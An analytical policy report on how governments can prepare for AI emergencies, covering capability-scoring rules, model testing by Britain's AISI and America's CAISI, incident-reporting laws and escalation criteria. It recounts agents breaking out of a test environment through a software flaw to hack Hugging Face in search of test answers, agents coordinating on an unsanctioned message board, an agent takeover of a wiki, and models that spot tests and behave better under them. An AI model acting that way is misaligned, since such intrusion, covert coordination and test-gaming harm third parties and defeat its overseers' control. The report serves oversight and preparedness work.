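The ratings don't tell a government what to buy. For that it needs a decision rule, which expresses what it most wants to achieve. Two of the rules proposed by Mengesha and colleagues count the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions:

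No-regret score = number of scenarios where A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

Insurance score = number of scenarios where N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2

The no-regret rule favours capabilities that often help at a tolerable cost, while the insurance rule favours those that the government could not do without in a catastrophe. A footnote gives the condition for the insurance rule as S ≥ 2, but the note to a chart uses S = 3, which counts only threats to humanity's existence. The stricter version fits better with the team's description of insurance as cover for the worst case alone.

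The table uses invented scores for three capabilities and four scenarios to show how much the rule matters.

| Capability | Cyberattack on one country's hospitals (S = 1) | Attack on payment systems worldwide (S = 2) | Engineered pandemic (S = 2) | Escaped model takes over critical systems (S = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn operators of essential services | N 0, E 2, X 1 | N 0, E 2, X 1 | N 0, E 2, X 1 | N 0, E 2, X 1 |
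| Make a developer withdraw a model | N 0, E 2, X 2 | N 1, E 2, X 2 | N 1, E 2, X 2 | N 0, E 1, X 2 |
| Shut down data centres | N 0, E 2, X 3 | N 0, E 2, X 3 | Not applicable | N 1, E 3, X 2 |

Warnings help a little in every scenario, but operators could get the same information from their suppliers or the news. Making a developer withdraw a model stops attackers who rely on the company's service, but does almost nothing about a copy that has already left the company's computers. Only shutting down data centres stops the escaped model. In the two cyberattacks, a shutdown would have severe side effects because it would cut off many customers who were in little danger.

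| Rule | Warn operators | Withdraw a model | Shut down data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Insurance with S ≥ 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Insurance with S = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each rule ranks a different capability first. Unless the government has chosen a rule beforehand, a minister could pick any of the three capabilities and cite the same ratings to justify the choice.

The formulas can also reward harmful capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret capability as one that is useful whatever happens and never backfires, but their formula counts only the scenarios in which it does well. Shutting down data centres does severe harm in half of the invented scenarios and still earns a point. The insurance formula sets no limit on side effects, so a drastic power could score well however much damage it did. A government using these rules would be wise to add a veto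 for any capability that scores X = 3 too often.

Neither formula includes D, so a high score shows that a capability is worth having, but not whether a government must build it now. If officials could send out warnings using an ordinary list of telephone numbers, for example, they could put off building a warning system, whatever its no-regret score. The capabilities to start on are those with a high score and D = 0 in most of the scenarios where they matter.

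### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues say their results illustrate the method more than they guide policy, because the pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. They compared five rules for ranking capabilities. Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under all but one. That rule counts only capabilities that can change the course of a crisis (E = 3) without severe side effects. Under it, mobilising institutions met the conditions in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployment (an AI system already in use) came first with 32%.

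The team suggests that if most rules agree, a government can start work before it has decided how much risk to accept. This would help because officials can argue about risk for years. But some of the agreement comes from how the rules are written. Four of the five use the same effectiveness condition, E ≥ 2, and the fifth uses a stricter one. Almost any emergency also requires coordination, so a rule that rewards breadth will tend to favour it. The finding still supports naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, since that costs very little, but it doesn't show that coordination would stop a crisis.

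The four kinds of threat differed more in how much of the response a government could improvise. For each kind, the team measured the gap between what the scenarios called for and what a competent government could manage without preparation. The gap was larger for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%) than for biological threats (38%) and cyber incidents (36%). This difference is plausible because most governments already have public health agencies and many have cyber security centres, but none has long experience of tracking down an escaped AI model.

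The scoring rules have a problem if some loss-of-control scenarios really do need 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. They count scenarios for each capability separately, as though every purchase brought some benefit, but the eleventh capability may be worth almost nothing without the twelfth. A government would then have to compare whole packages of capabilities, and it might reasonably decide to pay for full protection against one kind of threat and hardly any against another.

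At the other extreme, the team found no indispensable capability for one scenario, a race to build human-level AI. The team suggests that the list may have a gap, or that such a race is not the kind of emergency a rapid response could address.

The team acknowledges other limits to the method. It leaves out probabilities, but the mix of scenarios still affects how much weight each kind gets. In the invented example, replacing the pandemic with a second escaped-model scenario would reverse the order under the insurance rule with S ≥ 2, so that data-centre shutdowns scored 2 and model withdrawal 1. The method measures what a government would need, so each country would have to check separately what it already has. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would take 1,820 judgements from each complete set of raters. The team thinks language models could make some of these judgements,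 but only after somebody has checked their ratings against those of human experts.

The scores also leave out cost. They give an order of priority but not an amount to spend, and an expensive capability with few side effects scores the same as a cheap one. The Lords committee thought that British spending rules were already biased against preparation. Treasury guidance gives a benefit less weight the further in the future it falls, which penalises measures against disasters that may be decades off. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the committee that no minister would ever persuade the chancellor to spend more on "something that is not happening". The UK Parliament report cites research that puts the average benefit of reducing disaster risk at about four times the cost. The same calculation for an AI emergency would require an estimate of its likelihood, which experts can't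 agree on. In practice, the lack of an agreed estimate favours cheap measures, whichever rule a government adopts.

### Existing assessments

Governments could base such a system on existing ones. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment measures preparedness against the worst cases the government plans for. In 2026 it covered all 23 response capabilities, and a dedicated red team challenged the findings for the first time. The Cabinet Office says it is dealing with the systemic weaknesses the assessment found, but does not say what they were.

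Mengesha and colleagues regard this assessment as the only way Britain currently prepares for a sudden AI emergency, and it may be a narrow one. Officials test capabilities against the government's reasonable worst cases, which probably include no AI emergency if the register lists AI only as a chronic risk. The assessment would then cover AI through its effects. This is still useful because the UK Government deliberately prepares for consequences that many risks share, and hospitals need generators in a power cut whether or not an AI system caused it. But it does not help anyone work out how to stop the system. Adding a few AI scenarios to the worst cases would be a modest change to the existing process.

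The United States did something similar on a larger scale in the 2000s. The Department of Homeland Security wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to produce its Target Capabilities List, which set out what the country's emergency services should be able to do. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. The scenarios also stayed fixed while the threats changed. A library of AI scenarios written mostly by people worried about one danger would be skewed too, and after the events of July 2026 that danger could easily be escaped models. Choosing the questions before the scenarios partly guards against this, and rewriting the library on a fixed schedule would also help.

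British officials can also use *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science published in June 2026. It describes five possible worlds, built from six uncertainties such as how capable AI becomes, how secure it is and how far countries cooperate. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and defences mostly keep up with attackers. In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but powerful models are available to anyone and misuse is widespread. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", progress is steady, with large-scale job losses in the second. In "Take-Off", AI surpasses human experts, safety comes second to a race between the United States and China, and AI systems that resist control run critical services.

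In 2023, the scenarios began as 32 combinations of extreme outcomes. Officials removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition rewrites them and adds a more hopeful one. The office gives no probabilities. It assumes that the British government does nothing new, so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario.

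These worlds help test whether a policy would survive in different conditions, but they don't describe how an emergency would unfold hour by hour or which official would have to act. In a first attempt to connect the worlds to specific emergencies, Mengesha and colleagues judged that every emergency in their library could happen in at least two of the five worlds. They take this as a sign that their list of needs is robust under the government's own view of the future, but two out of five is a low standard for robustness. They also acknowledge that their emergencies fit "Take-Off" much better than "Slow Burn", which rules most of them out. Someone who expects AI progress to slow down soon therefore has reason to discount much of the library, and would probably give more weight to the cyber and biological scenarios.

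### If-then commitments

None of these methods specifies when to act. An if-then commitment does, by tying a specific action to a specific finding. The "if" is usually a dangerous ability that testers might discover in a model, and the "then" is a measure that somebody has promised to take. Nobody has to predict when the ability will appear. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the idea was first proposed for countries, but AI developers have been the ones to adopt it, in their voluntary safety policies.

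A government could, for example, commit the responsible department to rehearse cutting off rented computers within 60 days of official tests showing that a model can break out of a secured network and copy itself. This example is invented, but its condition is plausible given the self-copying tests and the escape in July. If a government had made this commitment at the start of the year, the deadline would probably have passed by December.

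Committing in advance to act when a threshold is crossed lets a government settle the threshold while people can still discuss it calmly. It also lets the government put off an expensive measure without forgetting about it. This would fill a gap in the method of Mengesha and colleagues, who acknowledge that it identifies what a government should be able to do but not when to pay for it. The government could build the no-regret capabilities first and wait for a trigger before building the more expensive ones.

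Developers' experience with these commitments is not very encouraging. Mengesha and colleagues report that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Competition also weakens the commitments. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify. A government doesn't face the same commercial pressure, but it may be tempted to dispute a test result if the promised action is costly. Climate negotiators have had similar trouble because countries find it harder to act together when they disagree about where a dangerous threshold lies.

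An if-then commitment works only if the government can find out that the "if" has happened and can carry out the "then". Carrying it out requires the same staff and legal powers as any other plan. A company's threshold triggers the company's own measures, and officials who rely on the company to report that a model has crossed it may hear late. A government that wants its own triggers needs its own means of testing the models.

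## How can a government learn what frontier AI can do?

A government can learn about frontier AI by testing models, requiring companies to report incidents, and gathering intelligence. It also needs its own experts to interpret what it finds. Most of the facts are first known only inside a few companies. Ball and Frazier (2026) note in *Kicking the Tires* that developers increasingly understand what their models can do weeks or months before those who must defend against misuse can prepare. A government that has committed to act once models reach a dangerous ability must therefore decide how far to rely on developers to tell it when that happens.

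### How a test works

In pre-deployment testing, a developer lets testers examine a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Developers often give CAISI a version with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards include the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Removing them shows testers what an attacker could get from a stolen copy or by tricking the public version.

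Testers give the model tasks that matter for security and compare its performance with people's. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Mythos on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. Ball and Frazier report that Mythos could carry out the attack with some reliability. The institute also studies how well safeguards hold up, how reliably models behave as their developers intend, and whether models could copy themselves or evade human control.

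A low score doesn't prove that a model is safe. In July 2026, AISI warned that developers and policymakers may underestimate models if they rely on low-budget tests (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). With more computing power, a model can work on a problem for longer and try more approaches. A government that sets a threshold for action should therefore also set the test budget, because a model that stays below the threshold on a small budget could exceed it on a larger one.

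### Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to that meeting; Sunak recalled that the company heads said the pace of development surprised even them. The government set up a taskforce that year, which grew into AISI, and Sunak announced the new institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November.

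The new body had £100 million and wide exemptions from civil service rules on hiring and pay. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) report in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that it assembled a team of leading AI researchers within three months. The money and the novelty of the work presumably helped, as well as the exemptions. But Negele and colleagues say that less flexible hiring and pay make it harder for the EU's AI Office to attract technical staff quickly.

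By mid-2026 AISI had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its parent department, DSIT, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the government announced another £120 million for it in October.

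AISI's tests have also given Britain some diplomatic influence. After the Mythos results, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute. She planned to publish guidance in July on best practice for evaluating models (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). A country without such a team could borrow the institute's methods, but it would still need access to the models.

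Britain gets this access by agreement. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had received Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). Later in the year, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and an opposition leader raised the report with the prime minister in the Commons (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). No British law required Anthropic to hand the model over, and even an institute with excellent staff can't test a model it doesn't receive.

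### The American testing centre

CAISI, which the Trump administration renamed in the autumn, relies on similar agreements and has much less money. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the new administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow CAISI to examine models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

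By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is roughly two a month since the first agreements. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two evaluations a month might cover five developers' main releases if each needed only a quick look. But if AISI is right that the most informative tests may be expensive, CAISI probably has to choose between testing many models lightly and testing a few thoroughly.

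Government testers are short of time as well as money. Ball and Frazier suggest that developers give CAISI models with new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If the centre found a serious threat to computer systems, it could alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA could then pay for emergency help with defences, but only if its director found that a specific significant incident was likely to occur imminently. Ball and Frazier favour a voluntary arrangement partly because they doubt that the president has the legal power to require testing. They argue that companies would agree to it, which is plausible because no company wants to be blamed for a wave of attacks after skipping a government test. The argument is weaker for a company racing a rival to release a model.

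Outside partners can stretch a small budget. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with the centre. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers can reuse on different models instead of designing a new test each time. Government staff still have to run the benchmark and decide what the scores mean.

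In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

By November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. ABC News reported that officials had asked its staff to answer informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Supporters of closer ties think the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Publishing regularly would be the simplest way to answer the critics, since outside researchers could compare the centre's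 results with their own.

### Intelligence and classified data

To judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know what would help, and governments keep much of that information secret. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET also wants CAISI and the national laboratories to keep using classified data to test for chemical and biological risks.

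Intelligence agencies can also learn who is trying to steal models and how. CSET warns that the Chinese government could quickly adapt a stolen American model to its own purposes. Companies see attacks on their own systems that the agencies may miss. Both sides gain from sharing this information, although agencies will hold back anything that could expose a source.

Secrecy makes it harder to use the best people. The AI Security Institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. But according to its guidance for applicants, security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every role needs clearance, so a researcher from abroad could start testing models soon after arriving but wait years to see classified intelligence about them.

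It also makes mistakes harder to catch. Under Executive Order 14409, the US National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for hacking ability and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Outside assessment would take extra time, but the threshold is important enough to justify a second opinion. The public cannot easily check the wider process either. By 10 September the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

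### What companies must report

Besides testing what a model could do, governments can learn what it has already done from incident reports, which several laws require companies to make.

| Law | Incidents covered | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services (for imminent danger, an authority suited to the case) | Since January 2026 |
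| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | Disputed |

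California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls and materially increases the risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A company might therefore have no duty to report an escaped model that hurt nobody, even though a government could learn most from that kind of near miss. OpenAI publicly disclosed the July 2026 escape, but another company might not disclose one.

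Sources differ on whether the EU postponed Article 73. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 73 is in a different chapter, on monitoring systems after they reach the market, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 probably still applies legally. In practice it seems to be delayed too, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, and few companies, if any, are likely to owe an Article 73 report before December 2027. The delay makes little difference to reports on frontier models, because Article 55 covers their developers separately.

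The deadlines suit investigators better than emergency teams. An attack as fast as WannaCry would have done most of its damage before a 72-hour report arrived. A 15-day report can still help officials warn others about a weakness or decide what to test for next.

### Who can act on a report

California's Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report. But SB 53 doesn't empower the office to inspect a model or order a company to withdraw it, and the office has no testing team like AISI's.

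The EU AI Office has much stronger powers than Britain's AISI, which has to ask for access. The Office can demand information from developers, examine models and, as a last resort, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But it has fewer experts than AISI and may struggle to analyse the information it receives. Its starting budget was €46 million, less than half of AISI's initial funding, and Negele and colleagues think its staff is too small to keep other EU institutions informed about the technology. It also has no mandate for defence or national security, which remain with the member states.

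No general US federal law requires developers to report AI incidents. CSET suggests that CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could receive sensitive information and pass it to whichever agency can use it. For example, a finding that a model is unusually good at hacking could go to the Department of Homeland Security. CSET sees a case for keeping such findings secret for a while to give officials time to respond, but warns that too much secrecy could create mistrust abroad and prevent outside groups from helping. A fixed date for publication would be a reasonable compromise, with extensions only for details that would help an attacker.

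Companies don't always know, or admit, that something is wrong. CSET therefore recommends a secure line for employees to tell the government that their company is breaking its safety promises or threatening national security. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. CSET also suggests paying whistleblowers, because speaking out could end a well-paid career. SB 53 already includes whistleblower protections, which may prove as valuable as its reporting deadline.

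### Permanent experts and the tools they use

Officials need somebody to tell them which test result or incident matters. AISI has a strategic awareness team that tracks warning signs and writes briefings for senior decision-makers. Negele and colleagues cite informed estimates that 300 or more people across AISI and DSIT work on such questions and on AI policy. Germany has AI units scattered across its ministries but no equivalent institute, and many of its best-qualified scientists work in Silicon Valley or for foreign institutes. France has grouped existing bodies into a national institute, INESIA, but critics worry about its unstable budget and rivalry between its members.

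Negele and colleagues argue that Europe has enough expertise and lacks mainly the political will to bring it into government. That is encouraging, because changing a hiring rule is easier than training a generation of researchers. But they may underestimate how hard it is to keep experts in government. Permanent staff will keep getting offers from AI companies after the novelty of the job has worn off, so an exemption from civil service pay scales has to last as long as the institute does.

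Expert advice also has to reach the people who need it. The British government decided in 2026 to place AISI in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. The move should help test results reach the prime minister sooner. AISI's directors can also write to the prime minister, as Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Parliament has had more trouble reaching the institute. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that it had waited almost two months for an answer to its meeting request and was then offered a date when its members were away. If legislators hear little from the government's experts, they will rely more on companies and campaigners when they write laws.

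Governments may also fall behind because officials don't use AI enough themselves. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US federal government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies. If the gap grows, the paper argues, the government would be unable to respond to serious dangers from AI or oversee organisations that use the technology better. The paper also warns that a crisis could push agencies to adopt AI in a hurry, before anyone has had time to secure it.

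People who use a new model every day may notice a change in its abilities before a formal test confirms it. An investigation into hundreds of AI agents could produce more records than any team could read, so investigators would need AI to search them. But an agency that relied on a developer's model to investigate that developer would have to check the results by other means.

Forethought acknowledges that adopting AI too fast could let somebody manipulate government decisions through a badly secured system, or could speed up an arms race. It therefore favours steps that make adoption easier and safer, such as hiring technical staff, funding NIST properly, simplifying procurement and modernising old computer systems. The first two look like the best place to start because they would also improve testing, whatever happened to adoption.

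### A preparedness report for Europe

Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order a report on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. The report would take six months and cover how Europe could benefit from AGI without becoming dependent on foreign systems, how its institutions could adapt, and how it could help keep the world stable.

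The model for the proposed AGI report is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, had the backing of the European Commission's president and a dedicated team of 11. The AGI report would likewise need a well-known, independent lead author who reported directly to the president, and a team that included AI researchers. To recruit those researchers, the lead author might have to offer several times normal EU salaries. The report would specify who should carry out each recommendation and by when.

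They want the report to say, among other things, when the EU should switch to faster decision-making. They suggest the trigger could be a model that works through month-long tasks on its own, or a credible demonstration that AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone would have to verify either one, so the report would be of limited use unless the EU also built a stronger testing team.

Negele and colleagues prefer a report to an immediate list of measures because Europe has not yet settled its priorities or faced the trade-offs between them. They concede that many of Draghi's recommendations have not been carried out. A six-month study could also be out of date soon after publication because the technology is changing so fast. Its main value would be political, because it would give European leaders grounds to pay for a permanent team that keeps its findings current.

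### What tests miss

Pre-deployment testing works best when the danger begins with a model's release. The models that escaped in July 2026 were still in OpenAI's own test environment, so a check shortly before release would have come too late. Companies also use their strongest models internally, for research and programming, before the public can use them. In November, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that they had found these stronger models hard to control in internal tests. It also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that never planned to release a model might never reach the stage at which it normally invites government testers.

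CAISI has tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. But the companies write these assessments themselves, and the state has no testers of its own to check them.

Tests can mislead even when a government has full access. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, which casts doubt on tests of behaviour in particular. Most tests also examine one model at a time, but many copies working together may do things that a single copy would not.

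### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators who work inside a company can fill some of these gaps. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups work within agreed limits and publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

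An evaluator inside the company can follow a model through development, talk to the people building it and see how they use it. Access to the company's records can also reveal what a standard test would miss. When METR investigated OpenAI's July incident, it found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on the outside platform. Testers examining a single copy would probably not have found this.

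Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to the examiners whom US regulators place in large banks. But bank examiners are public officials with legal powers, and a bank cannot choose its examiners or end the arrangement. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. They have no general duty to tell a government what they find, and they may be reluctant to lose access that few other outsiders have.

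A government could still benefit from these arrangements without employing the evaluators. It could ask companies to let the evaluators alert AISI or CAISI directly about any urgent danger before publishing a report. Companies would have to agree unless a law required it, and AISI or CAISI would need someone who could understand the warning.

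## What has to be settled before an AI emergency?

After an alert from inside an AI company, officials have to confirm the problem, judge how serious it is, put an agency in charge, contain the AI system, inform the public and decide when normal work can resume. They can settle much of this beforehand without knowing what the emergency will be.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to check whether the US federal government was ready for an AI emergency. They imagined three emergencies and asked how the government would detect each one, what it could do and what it lacked. In the first, a company uses a new model to automate much of its research. Research speeds up tenfold, and the model becomes able to copy itself and resist shutdown. In the second, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them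 run it. In the third, users get around a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons.

The team's ten recommendations include regular government interviews with laboratory employees, a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, inspectors inside the companies, a federal AI emergency unit, written plans with agreed triggers, and drills. In the first scenario, the company's safety staff fear that the model will hack its way out of the research network, and the most worried employees don't know whom in government to call. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked their way out, although they were trying to cheat on a test rather than take over research.

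### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an isolated environment with the usual safeguards reduced. The agents taking the test inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might have the test answers. They reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that fetched approved software from outside, and then broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and CyberScoop.

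| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI staff see agents using an internal message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity during a test, and OpenAI lets the test continue |
| 4 July | Artifactory fails, and OpenAI takes it offline and cancels the stolen credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems |
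| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack has affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals agents attacking the company's own network |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not who was running the agent. OpenAI had seen warning signs for two months and still approached Hugging Face as a worried customer. The alert on 19 July came from activity that OpenAI says was not part of the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI found the connection partly by luck. Hugging Face might have found it anyway, because its investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server.

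The first officials to hear of the attack were probably police or federal investigators. Hugging Face, the victim, notified unnamed law enforcement agencies after noticing suspicious activity, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Those agencies would have known about the attack but not about OpenAI's part in it. On 23 July, it was still unclear whether OpenAI had told any federal agency before its public announcement. The FBI declined to comment, and the White House cyber office had not answered. By that day, President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (Reuters, 2026).

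According to public accounts, the two companies and their outside experts contained the break-in while officials asked questions and proposed laws. Members of Congress introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous models and another on independent audits. On 31 July, the chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). California's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under state law, Mission Local reported. The state's attorney general announced an investigation into the break-in.

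### Noticing the problem

OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but the decision-making after its alarm failed. A plan can settle in advance who must look at such an alarm and who may let a test continue after one. Companies need this rule more than governments do, but a government could ask to see it before an emergency and check later whether staff had followed it.

Governments still depend heavily on developers to notice trouble. A RAND Corporation report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. For open models, which anyone can download and modify, there may be no monitoring.

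A hotline like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed might have shortened the confusion in July. Suppose OpenAI had used one to report the compromised Artifactory service on 4 July. When Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown AI agent, an official with both reports could have asked OpenAI whether the agent was its own. This would work only if the same office received reports from AI companies and victims, and if the police knew to pass reports on to it.

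The office should also take reports from people with no official role. In a separate incident in May, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the EU's AI Office, discovered the takeover.

### Deciding how serious it is

Officials then need a rule for how widely to raise the alarm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident requires other countries to act. The possible outcomes are "escalate", which calls for international coordination; "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support; and "discard". The last column of the table is an illustration and is not from the paper.

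| Criterion | Question | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did somebody take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? | Arguably, through loss of control |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Probably |
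| 5. Harm | Is there recognised harm, and does it rate 4 or 5 out of 5? | Harm, but probably below 4 |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? | Apparently not |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? | No sign of this |
| 8. Near miss | Has it exposed a weakness that others share? | Yes |

The classification depends on the third criterion, loss of control. If OpenAI lost control of its agents, the incident goes straight to "escalate", regardless of how much harm it did. If not, the near-miss criterion makes it an "alert". For days, OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing, but it could stop them once it knew. That might not count as loss of control under a strict definition, which requires that operators can't readily stop the system. The shutdown bill in Congress uses a looser definition, which covers any risky action that the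 developer did not intend. Governments would do well to choose a definition before an emergency, because during one the developer will have a reason to prefer the strict definition.

Immediate escalation has a precedent in public health. Countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI needs similar triggers where the time to act is short, the likely damage is severe and permanent, and nobody can see the whole chain of events. For example, a developer may know that somebody has stolen a model but be unable to see what the thief does with it.

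Their fourth criterion covers small harms that add up. At its peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. One image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, but millions together would rate 4 or 5. The team borrows the idea of combining incidents from EU rules for banks, which already require firms to add up computer failures with the same root cause.

Some harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT. An alarm triggered by the presence of such harm would never stop. Gomez and colleagues suggest triggering it when the rate, severity or spread changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Officials would need a baseline from ordinary times, which they can't collect after an emergency has started.

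The team tried the criteria on ten real and adapted incidents. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The discarded cases include an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, presumably because the AI's part in it was too uncertain. That is worrying if the aim is to catch biological and chemical threats early. Because the team both designed the criteria and chose the incidents, the exercise is better at exposing weaknesses than at showing how often the criteria would be right.

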